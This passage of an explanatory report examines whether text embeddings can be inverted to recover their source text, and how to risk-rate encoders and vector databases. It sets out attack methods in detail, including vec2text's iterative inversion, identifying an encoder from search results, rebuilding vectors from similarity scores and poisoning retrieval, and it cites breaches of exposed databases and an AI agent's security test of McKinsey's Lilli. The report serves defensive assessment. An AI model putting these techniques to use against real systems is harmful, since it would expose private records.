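# Do embeddings leak the data they encode, and how should systems that store them be risk-rated?

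## What an embedding is and why its component is often rated low risk

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from a text, image or other input so that similar inputs get similar lists. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots that answer from a company's own documents depend on embeddings because a computer can compare two lists of numbers far faster than it can compare the meanings of two passages. An embedding is also called a vector. The model that computes it is called an encoder, and a vector database stores many embeddings and returns those nearest to a query.

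Organisations that rate their AI components by risk often place encoders and vector databases near the bottom because these components don't generate text or images. They sometimes do this without checking what data the vectors were made from.

### From a text to a ranking

An encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Those vectors pass through many layers of arithmetic that mix information between the tokens, and the model then typically averages them into one vector for the whole text. Developers train encoders on pairs of related texts, such as a question and the passage that answers it, adjusting the model until the vectors for the two texts are close together. Each model produces vectors of a set length, so a five-word question and a full page both become 768 numbers in the open encoder GTR-base, or 1,536 in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

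The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. Suppose the question "How do I reset my password?" becomes (1, 2, 2), a help page on recovering a lost login becomes (2, 1, 2), and the canteen's opening hours become (2, 2, −1). These vectors are invented and have three numbers instead of 768. Each has length 3, the square root of 1 + 4 + 4. For the help page, the top line is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the score is 8/9, or 0.89. For the canteen, it is 2 + 4 − 2 = 4, so the score is 4/9, or 0.44, and the help page ranks first. Doubling every number in the help page's vector would leave its score at 0.89.

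That calculation can be done without the words, so a company can send its vectors to an outside search service and keep the documents on its own systems. Much of the argument for a low risk rating starts from this fact.

### Where the vectors sit

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design in which documents found by search go into a language model's prompt before it answers. Cloudflare, a network company that sells a vector database, describes the steps in its developer documentation (2026). The developer runs every document through an encoder and stores the vectors. When a user asks a question, the same encoder turns it into a vector, and the database returns the stored vectors closest to it. The application looks up the passages those vectors came from and adds them to the prompt, and the language model writes the answer.

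Many systems put a second model, called a ranker, between the search and the language model. It reads the question alongside each retrieved passage, scores the match and reorders the list. The ranker and the language model both work on text, so the system has to keep the readable passages somewhere. They may be in separate storage or in the vector database itself, attached to each vector as metadata, which Cloudflare's documentation allows for. In the second case, anyone who copies the database also gets the text, so it hardly matters whether the vectors can be decoded.

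### What a risk tier is attached to

A risk tier is a level, such as low, medium or high, that decides which controls, tests and approvals something needs. A low tier might require a short self-assessment and default access settings, while a high tier might require an outside security test, sign-off from a privacy officer and a yearly review. The tier matters mostly because it lets people skip checks, such as an inversion test on a component that the register lists as low risk.

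Organisations can assign a risk tier to a component, a whole system or a use, and the tiers can differ for the same software. Suppose a hospital installs an encoder and a vector database. Rated as a component, the pair is search software with no data in it. Rated as a system, it includes the 400,000 patient letters the hospital has loaded, the staff accounts that can query them and the vendor that hosts the index. A rating of the use depends on what people do with the results, so finding the right form could be rated differently from choosing which patients to call back for treatment. Problems arise when a team applies a rating from one level to another. For example, someone approves the encoder as low risk while it is indexing public leaflets, and two years later, with that approval still in the software catalogue, another department fills the same index with patient letters.

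### Three premises behind the low rating

The case for a low rating rests on three claims about the component:

- Unreadability: nobody can look at a vector and tell what it encodes.
- Loss: encoding discards too much for anyone to recover the input.
- Inertness: a component that writes nothing and takes no action can do little harm.

A person can't read the data in an embedding by looking at its numbers. Jack Morris, a researcher who works on inverting embeddings, explains in The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* (2024) that training only requires similar texts to get similar vectors, so the individual numbers can be anything, and they change with the model's random starting point. Morris imagines an engineer who watches a database fill with rows of "random-seeming numbers" and feels reassured because the customer documents themselves stay inside the company. Quanta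 Magazine quotes the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick as saying that the features inside such vectors seem to be "a grab bag of stuff."

Meilisearch, a search company, tells customers in its help page *Data Privacy with Vectors & Embedders* (2025) that if they want to avoid sending data outside, they can compute embeddings themselves and upload those, so that "no raw text ever leaves your systems". This is accurate about text but doesn't address how much the vectors reveal. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) reports that platforms across the industry use the same reasoning, presenting storage as safe because third-party services receive embeddings and no text, and encouraging customers to upload private data.

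An attacker would train a second model to recover the input from the vector, and whether that works depends on how much of the input the vector retains. A vector being unreadable to people is therefore weak evidence of low risk unless the embedding also discards enough of the input to prevent recovery.

The belief that embedding loses the original data has respectable backing. Cloudflare's documentation calls an embedding "a one-way representation". Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe the common assumption that embeddings are "privacy-preserving by construction" because they keep the meaning and drop the wording. Morris sets out a technical argument for this view before attacking its conclusion. No function can add information to its input, and some functions inside an encoder destroy information, such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number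 with zero. Hussain (2026), in *How Harvey Secures Embeddings at Scale*, a post from a company that sells AI tools to law firms, describes embedding as compression, and in most people's experience the original can't be recovered after heavy compression.

But an embedding can lose some information without losing enough to protect the text. Morris gives the sizes for a short text of 32 tokens, about 25 words. A vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 24,576 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, so the whole text needs at most 480 bits, about a fiftieth of the vector's size. Not all of the vector's capacity is usable, and a text longer than about 1,600 tokens would no longer fit at 15 bits per token. The claim about loss may therefore hold for a chapter but not for a sentence, so the size of the pieces a system encodes is worth recording.

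Hussain makes a different objection. Cryptographers designed hash functions to be irreversible and spent decades attacking their own designs to check. Embeddings are meant to preserve structure so that other software can use it, which is nearly the opposite goal. On this view, "one-way" describes how people normally use an encoder (text goes in, numbers come out) and doesn't limit what a determined person could do with the numbers.

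Some organisations have nevertheless built privacy practices on the claim. Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should keep no more personal data than it needs, and Elaasar and Lopes give compliance with such policies as a reason for storing only embeddings. Cursor, a code editor with AI features, is an example. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reproduces parts of its security page. In "privacy mode", which Cursor said half its users had switched on, the company keeps no customer code on its servers beyond a single request, but it does keep the embeddings of that code, with disguised file paths. Cursor knew of the research on reversal and judged that an attack "would be somewhat difficult to do here", because published attacks needed access to the encoder and worked on short strings in large vectors. It also acknowledged that someone who broke into the vector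 database could learn things about the code. This position is more careful than calling embeddings "one-way", but it depends on those two limits of published attacks, either of which could change.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field has traditionally seen sending service providers embeddings instead of text as a way to preserve privacy. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) takes the idea further with a system named STEER, in which the user's device runs its own small encoder. The device first collects the vectors that its encoder and the server's produce for the same harmless texts, and uses them to work out a mapping between the two. It then encodes the real query locally, applies the mapping, and sends only the resulting approximate vector to the server. STEER assumes that this vector is accurate enough for search but too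 inaccurate for reconstructing the text, rather than that ordinary embeddings are safe.

None of the works named so far argues for inertness. It seems to be mainly a default assumption, made when reviewers following a process built around harmful output find none and move on. An encoder cannot insult a customer, invent a legal precedent or send an email. If a RAG system gives dangerous advice, the language model wrote it, so a reviewer can reasonably want to focus scrutiny there.

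A component that writes nothing and takes no action can still cause harm if the data it holds is disclosed. Organisations guard a backup tape according to what is on it, even though the tape writes nothing and takes no action either. The component also affects the language model's answers, because the search step picks which passages the model reads. Anyone who can influence the search therefore has some influence over the answer. This would be true even if embeddings were perfectly irreversible, so whether they leak data cannot settle the rating alone.

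Some practitioners already disagree publicly with the low rating. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, used embeddings to reconstruct most of the short texts they tried, and concluded that embeddings need the same precautions as raw data. Willison (2024), in a blog entry with the same title, repeated that advice to anyone keeping private data in a vector database. Harvey, Hussain's company, treats its vectors as an extension of the customer's documents and applies the same retention rules and encryption controls to them.

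### Scoring a reconstruction

To test the claim about loss, researchers compare a reconstructed text with the original, using several scores. One reconstruction from Morris and colleagues shows how the scores differ. The original sentence reads "Nabo Gass (25 August, 1954 in Ebingen, Germany) is a German painter and glass ...". Their method improves its guess in rounds, and the second guess differed from the original only in the parentheses, which read "b. 18 August 1954 in Egeland, Germany".

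Ignoring punctuation and capitalization, the original has 15 words, the guess has 16, and 13 match. The word scores below are based on those counts. The researchers count tokens instead of words, so their software would give slightly different scores. The cosine similarity is the one they report.

| Score | How it works | This guess |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the guess equals the original; over a test set, the percentage that do | No |
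| Token F1 | Combines the share of the guess found in the original (13/16) with the share of the original found in the guess (13/15), regardless of order | 84 |
| ROUGE-L | The same combination, counting only the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order | 84 |
| BLEU | Takes the shares of the guess's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that occur in the original (13/16, 10/15, 7/14, 5/13) and multiplies them, then takes the fourth root; guesses shorter than the original lose points | 57 |
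| Cosine similarity | Encodes the guess and compares its vector with the original's | 0.99 |

Token F1 and ROUGE-L agree here because the matching words come in the right order. If the guess had ended "glass artist and painter", token F1 would have stayed at 84, while ROUGE-L would have dropped to 71 and BLEU to 28.

Morris and colleagues count only a perfect match as an exact match, while Elaasar and Lopes ignore capitalization and strip whitespace, which makes their percentages a little higher. A guess that misses a comma fails under both rules. The third guess about Gass failed for that reason, although a reader would have learned everything in the sentence from it.

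A high score can also overstate an attack's success. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the second guess still had the wrong day of birth and the wrong town, and each of the word scores drops as much for a wrong "the" as for a wrong town. A low score can understate it, because a garbled sentence that scores 20 on BLEU may contain a correct surname and diagnosis. None of the scores in the table distinguishes these cases, so a study concerned with personal data has to count names and facts separately, as Morris and colleagues did when they tested their method on clinical notes.

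## Establishing who can reach the vectors

The first step in rating an embedding component is to list everyone who could obtain its vectors. For each person, the assessor records whether they know which encoder produced the vectors, whether they can query it (send it texts and get vectors back), and whether they have paired data (texts with the vectors this encoder gives them). This matters because a vector that is useless on its own may be readable to someone who also has the encoder.

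Embedding inversion, the reconstruction of a text from its vector, depends on what an attacker can access. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) reviewed six published inversion attacks and found that each needs either access to the encoder or a leaked set of text-vector pairs. Five of the six query the encoder, and the other, *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, uses a small leaked set of pairs. Anyone who can query an encoder can also create pairs by sending it their own texts.

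Querying the encoder is usually easy. Open encoders such as GTR-base are free to download, and OpenAI sells access to its encoders. The main exception is an encoder that a company trained or adapted itself and keeps private.

### Five positions

The table gives the usual answers for a system with an off-the-shelf encoder. In it, attribute inference means predicting a fact about a text or its author, such as an illness, without reconstructing the text. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record is in the index. Retrieval poisoning means planting documents so that the search step returns them and they change the system's answer.

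| Position | Vectors they hold | Knows the encoder? | Can query it? | Has paired data? | Attacks that become possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder who copies the database | All stored vectors | Usually | Yes | Yes, if the database holds text; otherwise can make it | Reading any stored text, inversion, attribute inference |
| Company hosting the database | All stored vectors and each new query's vector | Yes, if it runs the encoder; otherwise often | Yes | Yes, if customers send text; otherwise can make it | The same as the intruder, plus following what users ask |
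| Another customer on a shared index | Only their own, unless the separation fails | Usually, if all customers share one encoder | Yes | For their own documents | Membership inference; reading other customers' passages if the separation fails |
| User who sees only results or similarity scores | None | Can sometimes work it out | Yes, after identifying it | Can make it after identifying the encoder | Identifying the encoder, membership inference, rebuilding a vector from exact scores |
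| Outsider who can only add documents | None | Can guess | Yes, if the guess is right | Can make it if the guess is right | Retrieval poisoning |

An intruder who copies the database can usually find clues to which encoder produced the vectors. Vectors of 1,536 numbers suggest one of OpenAI's encoders, and some databases keep the encoder's name in their settings. If only some of the records include their text, the intruder can use those pairs of text and vector to attack the rest.

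The hosting company can see everything that intruder could copy, and it also receives new queries as users make them. The risk comes from its staff and from anyone who breaks into its systems. Antipov (2026), in *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку*, reported on 6 December that attackers had entered the cloud infrastructure of Qdrant, which makes a popular vector database, and gained administrative access to the systems that serve customers' clusters. Such access could let an attacker see what the host sees for many customers at once, so an assessor should count the host's administrators among the people who can reach the vectors, even if the customer's own network is secure.

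Customers who share an index depend on software to keep their records apart. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, warns in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* that information can leak between users or queries when several groups share a vector database. According to SC Media, a security news outlet, OWASP's 2026 guidance adds that customers may be able to infer things about each other's documents even with authentication.

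A database shared by several customers could leak information if it filters results by customer only after the search. Suppose it finds the ten vectors nearest to a query across all customers, then removes the ones that belong to other customers. A customer who asks for ten results and gets three has learned that seven of the nearest documents belong to someone else. Repeating this with queries about a particular company or drug would show whether another customer holds documents on it. Filtering by customer before the search would prevent this leak.

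### What search results and scores reveal

A user who sees only search results doesn't have the vectors and may not know which encoder the system uses. Raelijohn and colleagues tested whether such a user could identify the encoder. Their attacker sees which documents come back but not their order or scores, has a copy of the collection (a public one, such as Wikipedia), and has a list of candidate encoders that includes the right one. The attacker sends a query to the real system, runs the same query through each candidate, and compares the two sets of results using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of documents in both sets by the number in either. If the real system returns documents A, B, C, D and E and a candidate returns A, B, C, D and F, the index is 4/6, or 0.67. The attacker eliminates any candidate with an index below 1.

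Ordinary questions eliminate candidate encoders slowly because good encoders often retrieve the same documents for them. The researchers also tried strings of random letters, instructions such as "Short answer only", and questions about the system itself, whose vectors lie far from those of the documents. Some of these queries still distinguished the encoders when the system used a ranker or discarded results below a similarity threshold. The attacker needs a copy of the documents, so the attack doesn't directly threaten a private index. But when the collection is public, an undisclosed encoder is a poor reason for a low risk rating.

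Similarity scores can reveal more, because they are simple functions of the hidden vector. Take the help page from the earlier example, whose vector (2, 1, 2) becomes (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) when scaled to length 1. An attacker who can't see it sends three queries whose vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 2), and receives the scores 2/3, 1/3 and 8/9. The scores for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are the first two numbers of the hidden vector. The remaining number, z, comes from the score for (1, 2, 2):

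(2/3 + 2 × 1/3 + 2z) / 3 = 8/9, so z = 2/3

Recovering a vector of 768 numbers by the same algebra takes 768 scores from queries whose vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The attacker needs the encoder to compute the query vectors, and the same record has to appear in the results every time. Rounded scores add error, which extra queries can reduce. This attack matters most for systems that return a record number and a score but withhold the text, such as a tool that checks for duplicate patient files. Anyone who collects enough exact scores from such a tool could rebuild a vector and then try to invert it.

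### Outsiders who can add documents

An outsider can add content to a system without breaking in if it indexes public web pages, incoming emails or customer support tickets. A flaw can also let outsiders add to a private collection. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-57476* describes endpoints in Deloitte's AI Assist for Customer that let an attacker who knew certain parameters read from the system's RAG documents or insert new ones. Deloitte's product began requiring authentication on those endpoints on 25 March 2026. An assessor should record read and write access separately, since an outsider with write access alone can change the text the language model receives.

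### Databases open to the internet

UpGuard (2025), a company that looks for data leaks, surveyed the internet in April 2025 for Chroma, an open-source vector database. It found 1,170 reachable installations and asked each for its collections of documents, and 406, about a third, returned data. Chroma leaves authentication off by default, and an anonymous visitor to an unprotected installation can read and change records. UpGuard demonstrated this on a test installation by removing correct documents and adding misleading ones. Trend Micro (2025), a security company, reported finding more than 200 Chroma servers online without authentication in July 2025.

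Most of the 406 held little of value, and UpGuard judged that their owners were mainly experimenting. The count therefore says more about how often people leave these databases open than about how much sensitive data they expose. But other searches found serious material:

- Orca Security found open vector databases from several makers holding diagnoses, national ID numbers, facial recognition records and plaintext passwords. One contained support tickets in which customers had shared their login details, and Orca used these to enter customer accounts on other platforms.
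- LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes a Qdrant database with over a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining.
- UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) traces a leak from My Jedai, a small Russian chatbot company. Its Chroma database held survey responses from designers who work with Canva, an Australian design platform, with 571 email addresses. My Jedai secured it within a day of UpGuard's warning.

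Password protection fails if a flaw lets attackers bypass it. OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026) rates a flaw in Milvus, another open-source vector database, 9.8 out of 10 for severity. By default, versions before 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 opened a network port that let outsiders bypass authentication. HiddenLayer's *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* describes a flaw in Chroma's Python server, which could load an encoder named by the requester before checking the requester's permissions. An attacker could name a malicious model and take control of the server process. The flaw first appeared in version 1.0.0 and was still unpatched in 1.5.8, and 73% of the exposed installations HiddenLayer found were running 1.0.0 or later.

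In the largest case of vector access in this report, an AI agent run by the security company CodeWall broke into Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, during a security test on 28 February 2026. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the agent found 22 endpoints that required no login and used one weakness to gain read and write access to the production database. Within two hours it could reach 3.68 million passages from the RAG system and 46.5 million chat messages in plain text. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes CodeWall as saying the agent also reached more than 266,000 OpenAI vector stores.

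No attacker is known to have used inversion in any of these cases. Most involve researchers looking for weaknesses, so they show what a thief could have reached, and the databases whose contents the researchers described held readable text. But the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that thieves don't use inversion. A thief could copy the vectors and invert them on their own computer, so the inversion would leave nothing in the victim's logs, and a company that believed it had lost only numbers might not investigate further.

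### When the thief gets vectors without text

These cases support the objection that inversion isn't worth worrying about, because a thief who can read the text has no reason to reconstruct it. Orca Security says vector databases keep passages beside their vectors. A database that does this is a document store and needs at least the risk tier of the documents in it.

The objection fails where the vectors and the text are in different places, and this happens in several ordinary ways.

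Access to the vectors matters most clearly when the host stores embeddings but no text, as in Cursor's privacy mode. An attacker who breaches the host would then have to rely mainly on inverting the embeddings to recover the text. Customers who choose this arrangement are also likely to be those with sensitive data.

Backups can also separate vectors from the passages they encode. If the passages are in one system and the index is in another, a snapshot of the index contains only vectors and record numbers. Engineers may copy it to cheaper storage that more people can open, and it may stay there for years.

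Query logs are easy to overlook because they concern the people asking questions rather than the documents. A system may store a query's vector, but not its words, to speed up repeated searches or investigate poor results. Raelijohn and colleagues note that queries can be sensitive even when every document in the collection is public. Their example is a homework service for high school students, who might mention their name, their age or a relative's illness while asking for help. Raters who considered only the indexed documents would judge this system harmless.

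Deleting a document does not always delete its vector. If a patient asks the hospital to erase a letter, staff may delete it from the records system but leave its vector in the index, where it may be the only remaining trace of what the letter said. An assessor can check for this by adding a dummy letter, deleting it through the normal process, and searching for its record number in the index, the backups and the logs.

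The simplest way to find out whether a thief would get passages or only vectors is to export a few records using the credentials they would most likely steal. If the export includes passages, the risk tier can be based on them. If it includes only vectors, the rating depends on how much someone with those credentials could recover from the vectors.

### Where OWASP ranks the risk

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks security risks in software that uses large language models. Vector and embedding weaknesses ranked ninth, down from eighth in the 2025 edition. According to SC Media, the category covers poisoned search results, extraction of information and poorly separated data, so it is broader than inversion.

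Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists every change in rank and says that the scope of the vector category stayed the same. The category fell one place because misinformation and unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources) moved above it, while improper output handling dropped below it. The fall doesn't mean that OWASP found the risk had declined.

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. In the 2026 ranking, practitioners' votes make up three quarters of the weight and incident data the remaining quarter. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which had enough detail.

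Invicti, SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* don't report how many of the 6,639 incidents concerned vectors or embeddings, and the number can't be worked out from the category's rank. With the vote weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%, a category with hypothetical scores of 40 out of 100 from the vote and 0 from incidents would total 30, as would one with 20 from the vote and 60 from incidents. Ninth place is therefore compatible with either few recorded incidents or many.

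A low count would also be hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP ranks prompt injection first, although it would miss the top ten on incidents alone. In prompt injection, text given to a language model makes it behave in ways its developer didn't intend. OWASP says companies defend against it heavily, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. Exposed vector databases can go unrecorded for a different reason, which is that vulnerability databases mainly record software flaws, and a server whose owner never turned on authentication usually has none to report. Most of the 406 open Chroma databases that UpGuard found would probably be missing.

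The categories also overlap. OWASP ranks sensitive information disclosure second, and a vector database that leaks medical records could reasonably belong in that category. An organisation that cites ninth place to justify a low risk tier would be relying on a ranking that leaves out some of the most serious consequences of exposing the database.

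## Testing text recovery when the attacker has many text and vector pairs

Researchers have studied text recovery most closely when the attacker knows which encoder made the vectors and can query it freely. The attacker can then encode millions of texts and train a model to recover text from vectors. Someone who steals vectors made by an off-the-shelf encoder can usually do this, so for most systems this attack is the first to test.

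In an early attack, Song and Raghunathan (2020) predicted which words a sentence contained, without their order, and found 50–70% of them, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026). *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023) introduced GEIA, which gives the vector to a language model in place of a sentence's first word and trains the model to write the whole sentence. Vec2text, which Morris and colleagues published the same year, also encodes each reconstruction and uses the error to improve the next one.

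### How vec2text works

The attacker holds a stolen vector e and can run the encoder, written φ. They want the text x whose own vector points most nearly the same way as e:

x̂ = arg max over x of cos(φ(x), e)

Trying every text is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^144 possible texts of 32 tokens. Vec2text uses two trained models to steer the search:

1. The attacker encodes several million texts and trains a first model to write each text from its vector. For the open encoder GTR-base, Morris and colleagues used 5 million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens.
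2. Given a stolen vector, the first model writes a guess.
3. The attacker encodes the guess and compares its vector with the stolen one.
4. A second model, the corrector, writes a revised guess. It receives the stolen vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4, for up to 50 rounds in the 2023 experiments.

The corrector uses the difference between the stolen vector and the guess's vector to revise the guess. Suppose the stolen vector is that of the help page from the earlier example, (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), and the guess is "How do I reset my password?", whose vector at length 1 is (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The difference is (1/3, −1/3, 0), so the next guess needs a vector with a higher first number and a lower second one. The corrector learns from examples which words would make that change. The attacker runs the first model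 over the training texts and trains the corrector to turn each faulty guess into the true text.

The sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass shows how the guesses improve over the rounds. The first guess, "Nabo Gass (11 August 1974 in Erlangen, Germany) is an artist", had the right name and country but the wrong date and town, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. The fourth guess matched the sentence exactly, with a similarity of 1.00.

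The recovered content comes mostly from the stolen vector, not from the first model's knowledge of what people usually write, and the attacker extracts it by querying the encoder repeatedly. Morris and colleagues tested the first model's contribution by replacing its guess with random tokens. After 20 rounds, the method still recovered 50.0% of 32-token texts exactly, against 51.6% with the first model's guess. They also trained a corrector that never saw the vector of its own latest guess. It reached 4.2% after 50 rounds, while the corrector with feedback reached 52.0%.

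The attacker can also use the feedback to decide when to stop. Morris and colleagues found no sign of different texts sharing a vector, so a similarity of 1 is strong evidence that the guess is right. An attacker who inverts a thousand vectors can therefore tell which reconstructions to trust without seeing the originals.

The strongest version of vec2text also searches over several guesses at once. At the largest width Morris and colleagues tried, it keeps eight guesses, generates eight revisions of each, and carries forward the eight revisions whose vectors lie closest to the stolen one. Fifty rounds take up to 3,200 encoder queries per text. For a 32-token text, that costs about one cent at the 2023 price Morris and colleagues give for OpenAI's encoder, $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens.

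Cutting off an attacker's access to the encoder after a theft would reduce recovery but not prevent it. In *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Xiao (2026) trained an inverter on 2 million pairs. It fills in all the words of a text over a few passes and never queries the encoder during the attack. Its best exact-match rate on 32-token texts was 13.1%. Xiao attributes the gap with vec2text to the lack of a check on whether the output encodes back to the stolen vector.

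### Why a sentence can survive encoding

As the first section showed, a 32-token text needs at most 480 of the 24,576 bits in a vector of 768 numbers. Longer texts use up the space like this:

| Tokens in the text | Bits needed at 15 per token | Share of a 768-number vector |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 480 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,920 | 8% |
| 512 | 7,680 | 31% |
| 1,638 | 24,570 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 75,000 | 305% |

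The true limit could be higher or lower than 1,638 tokens. Real text needs fewer than 15 bits per token because language is predictable, which raises the limit. But training rewards an encoder only for placing related texts close together, not for using the full capacity of its vectors, and this lowers the limit. Even when a sentence fits well within the limit, only an experiment can show whether the encoder keeps its wording.

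### What vec2text recovered in 2023

Morris and colleagues attacked GTR-base and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which is older than the text-embedding-3 family. In the results below, the training and test texts came from the same collection. The last three columns give the scores when the attack searches over several guesses.

| Encoder and texts | Average tokens | Exact match, first guess | Exact match, 50 rounds | Exact match, 50 rounds and search | BLEU | Token F1 |
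|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% | 97.3 | 99 |
| ada-002, web passages | 31.8 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% | 83.4 | 96 |
| ada-002, web passages | 80.9 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 55.0 | 84 |

People usually quote the 92%, which was measured on 32-token texts with one open encoder, a test collection that matched the training data and the search that used the most compute. The 8% is just as easy to misread, because a token F1 of 84 means that about five tokens in six matched, so a reader would learn most of what an 81-token passage contained.

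The team also tested Vec2text on clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records with the patients' names removed. They used a version in which other researchers had inserted invented names. They kept only notes with at least one name, cut each to 32 tokens and encoded them with GTR-base. Vec2text recovered 89.2% of full names, while the first guess alone recovered 10.8%. It recovered only 26.0% of the notes exactly.

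For a risk rating, the 89.2% recovery rate for full names matters more than the 26.0% rate for exact matches. Most notes revealed a full name, so counting only exact matches would understate the risk. The remaining errors were often small, such as "Arpson" for the surname Arntson, which a thief with a staff list could correct. Recovery was less even for medical detail, with general words such as "arrived" and "transferred" recovered best and specific ones such as "hypoxic" (short of oxygen) worst.

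The experiment is a fair model of a system that encodes short fields one at a time, such as appointment reasons or triage comments. It doesn't show that 89% of the names in a hospital's database are recoverable, because real notes are far longer than 32 tokens, and text is harder to recover when a whole page is encoded into one vector.

### What happened when others repeated it

Seputis and colleagues reran the experiments in 2025 with the trained models Morris's team had released. They exactly recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia texts and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages, almost the same as the original results.

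Exact match varied widely between experiments, though. For 50 rounds without the search, it was 40.6% in the original paper's main results, 52.0% in its feedback experiment, and 59.1% in the reproduction. BLEU differed by less than a point between the main results and the reproduction. One misplaced comma turns a match into a miss, so a ten-point gap between two exact-match figures may mean little.

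The reproduction also showed that an inverter's results depend heavily on the length of text it was trained on. Morris and colleagues never released the model behind the 60.9% figure, which they had trained on web passages of up to 32 tokens. The reproduction team instead ran the released 128-token model on the same kind of text, and exact match fell to 4.8%. The encoder was the same, so the vectors held just as much information. A tester who reported 4.8% after running the public model on 32-token pieces would have badly understated the risk.

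Seputis and colleagues have no clear explanation for the drop. Short length can't be the whole cause, since the 128-token model recovered questions of about 16 tokens from the website Quora almost perfectly. The model may have done worse on the 32-token web passages because they stopped mid-sentence, while the questions and most of its training passages had an ending.

Across collections that vary in length, longer texts generally came back worse in both studies:

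| Collection | Average tokens | BLEU, 2023 | BLEU, 2025 | Token F1, 2023 | Token F1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Signal1M, short posts | 23.7 | 80.7 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 80.1 |
| MS MARCO, web passages | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| BioASQ, biomedical abstracts | 127.4 | 22.8 | 8.6 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
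| TREC-News, news articles | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 51.5 | 36.4 |

The inverter was trained on MS MARCO, which may explain why its 2025 score was slightly higher there than on the much shorter Signal1M posts. On most of the other collections, the 2025 scores are well below the 2023 ones. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original team used versions of the model with more training. They also found that the original team had tested as few as 90 texts from some collections, while they used 200 in the reproduction.

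The researchers also tested the inverters on passwords, which have no meaning for an encoder to capture, using a 2015 leak from the web host 000Webhost. The 128-token inverter had never trained on passwords, yet it recovered 36% of the easy ones (such as "josue12"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The GTR-base inverter recovered none, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Each password was the entire input, so the result applies most directly to systems that encode short fields or search queries, where someone may paste a password by mistake. A password inside a long support ticket would be harder to recover, but this experiment doesn't measure how much harder.

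### Why longer text is harder, and for whom

At the lengths researchers have tested, the size of the vector is not a reason to consider long passages safe. An 81-token passage needs about 1,215 bits, which is about 2.5% of the 49,152 bits in a text-embedding-ada-002 vector (1,536 numbers). Even with that much spare room, vec2text recovered only 8% of such passages exactly.

Part of the fall occurs because longer texts are less likely to be recovered exactly, even if per-token accuracy stays the same. An inverter that gets each token right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would recover 38% of 32-token texts exactly (0.97 to the power 32) and 8% of 81-token texts. But token F1 also fell, from 96 to 84, so individual tokens did become harder to recover.

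Averaging is a likely reason. If a vector were a plain average of its token vectors, changing one token in 32 would move it by 1/32 of the difference between the old and new token vectors. Changing one in 512 would move it by 1/512 of that difference, so the corrector would be following a signal sixteen times weaker. Real encoders mix tokens before averaging, so this is only a rough guide.

The attack matters as well as the vector. Morris and colleagues didn't look beyond 128 tokens, and a better inverter might get more out of a long passage. Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, give some evidence that it would. They were building a tool for exploring medical research, and they reconstructed summaries of clinical trials averaging 304 tokens. They scored each reconstruction by encoding it and taking its cosine similarity with the original:

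- Vec2text as released: 0.70
- Vec2text after more training, on whole summaries: 0.77
- Vec2text as released, with a separate vector for each section of the summary: 0.82
- ctELM, built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, from one vector for the whole summary: 0.87

These scores measure how well the recovered text captures the gist of the original. In the 2023 experiments, the first guess for GTR-base averaged 0.91 similarity with no exact matches, although similarities from different encoders aren't strictly comparable. A recovered summary that scores 0.87 probably names the right disease and kind of treatment but may get the dose or the number of patients wrong. If the document is about one patient, the disease may be the information that needed protecting.

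RAG systems usually split documents into pieces before encoding them. A developer who switches from whole pages to single paragraphs to improve search also makes each vector easier to invert, and should therefore review the system's risk tier.

### Current commercial encoders

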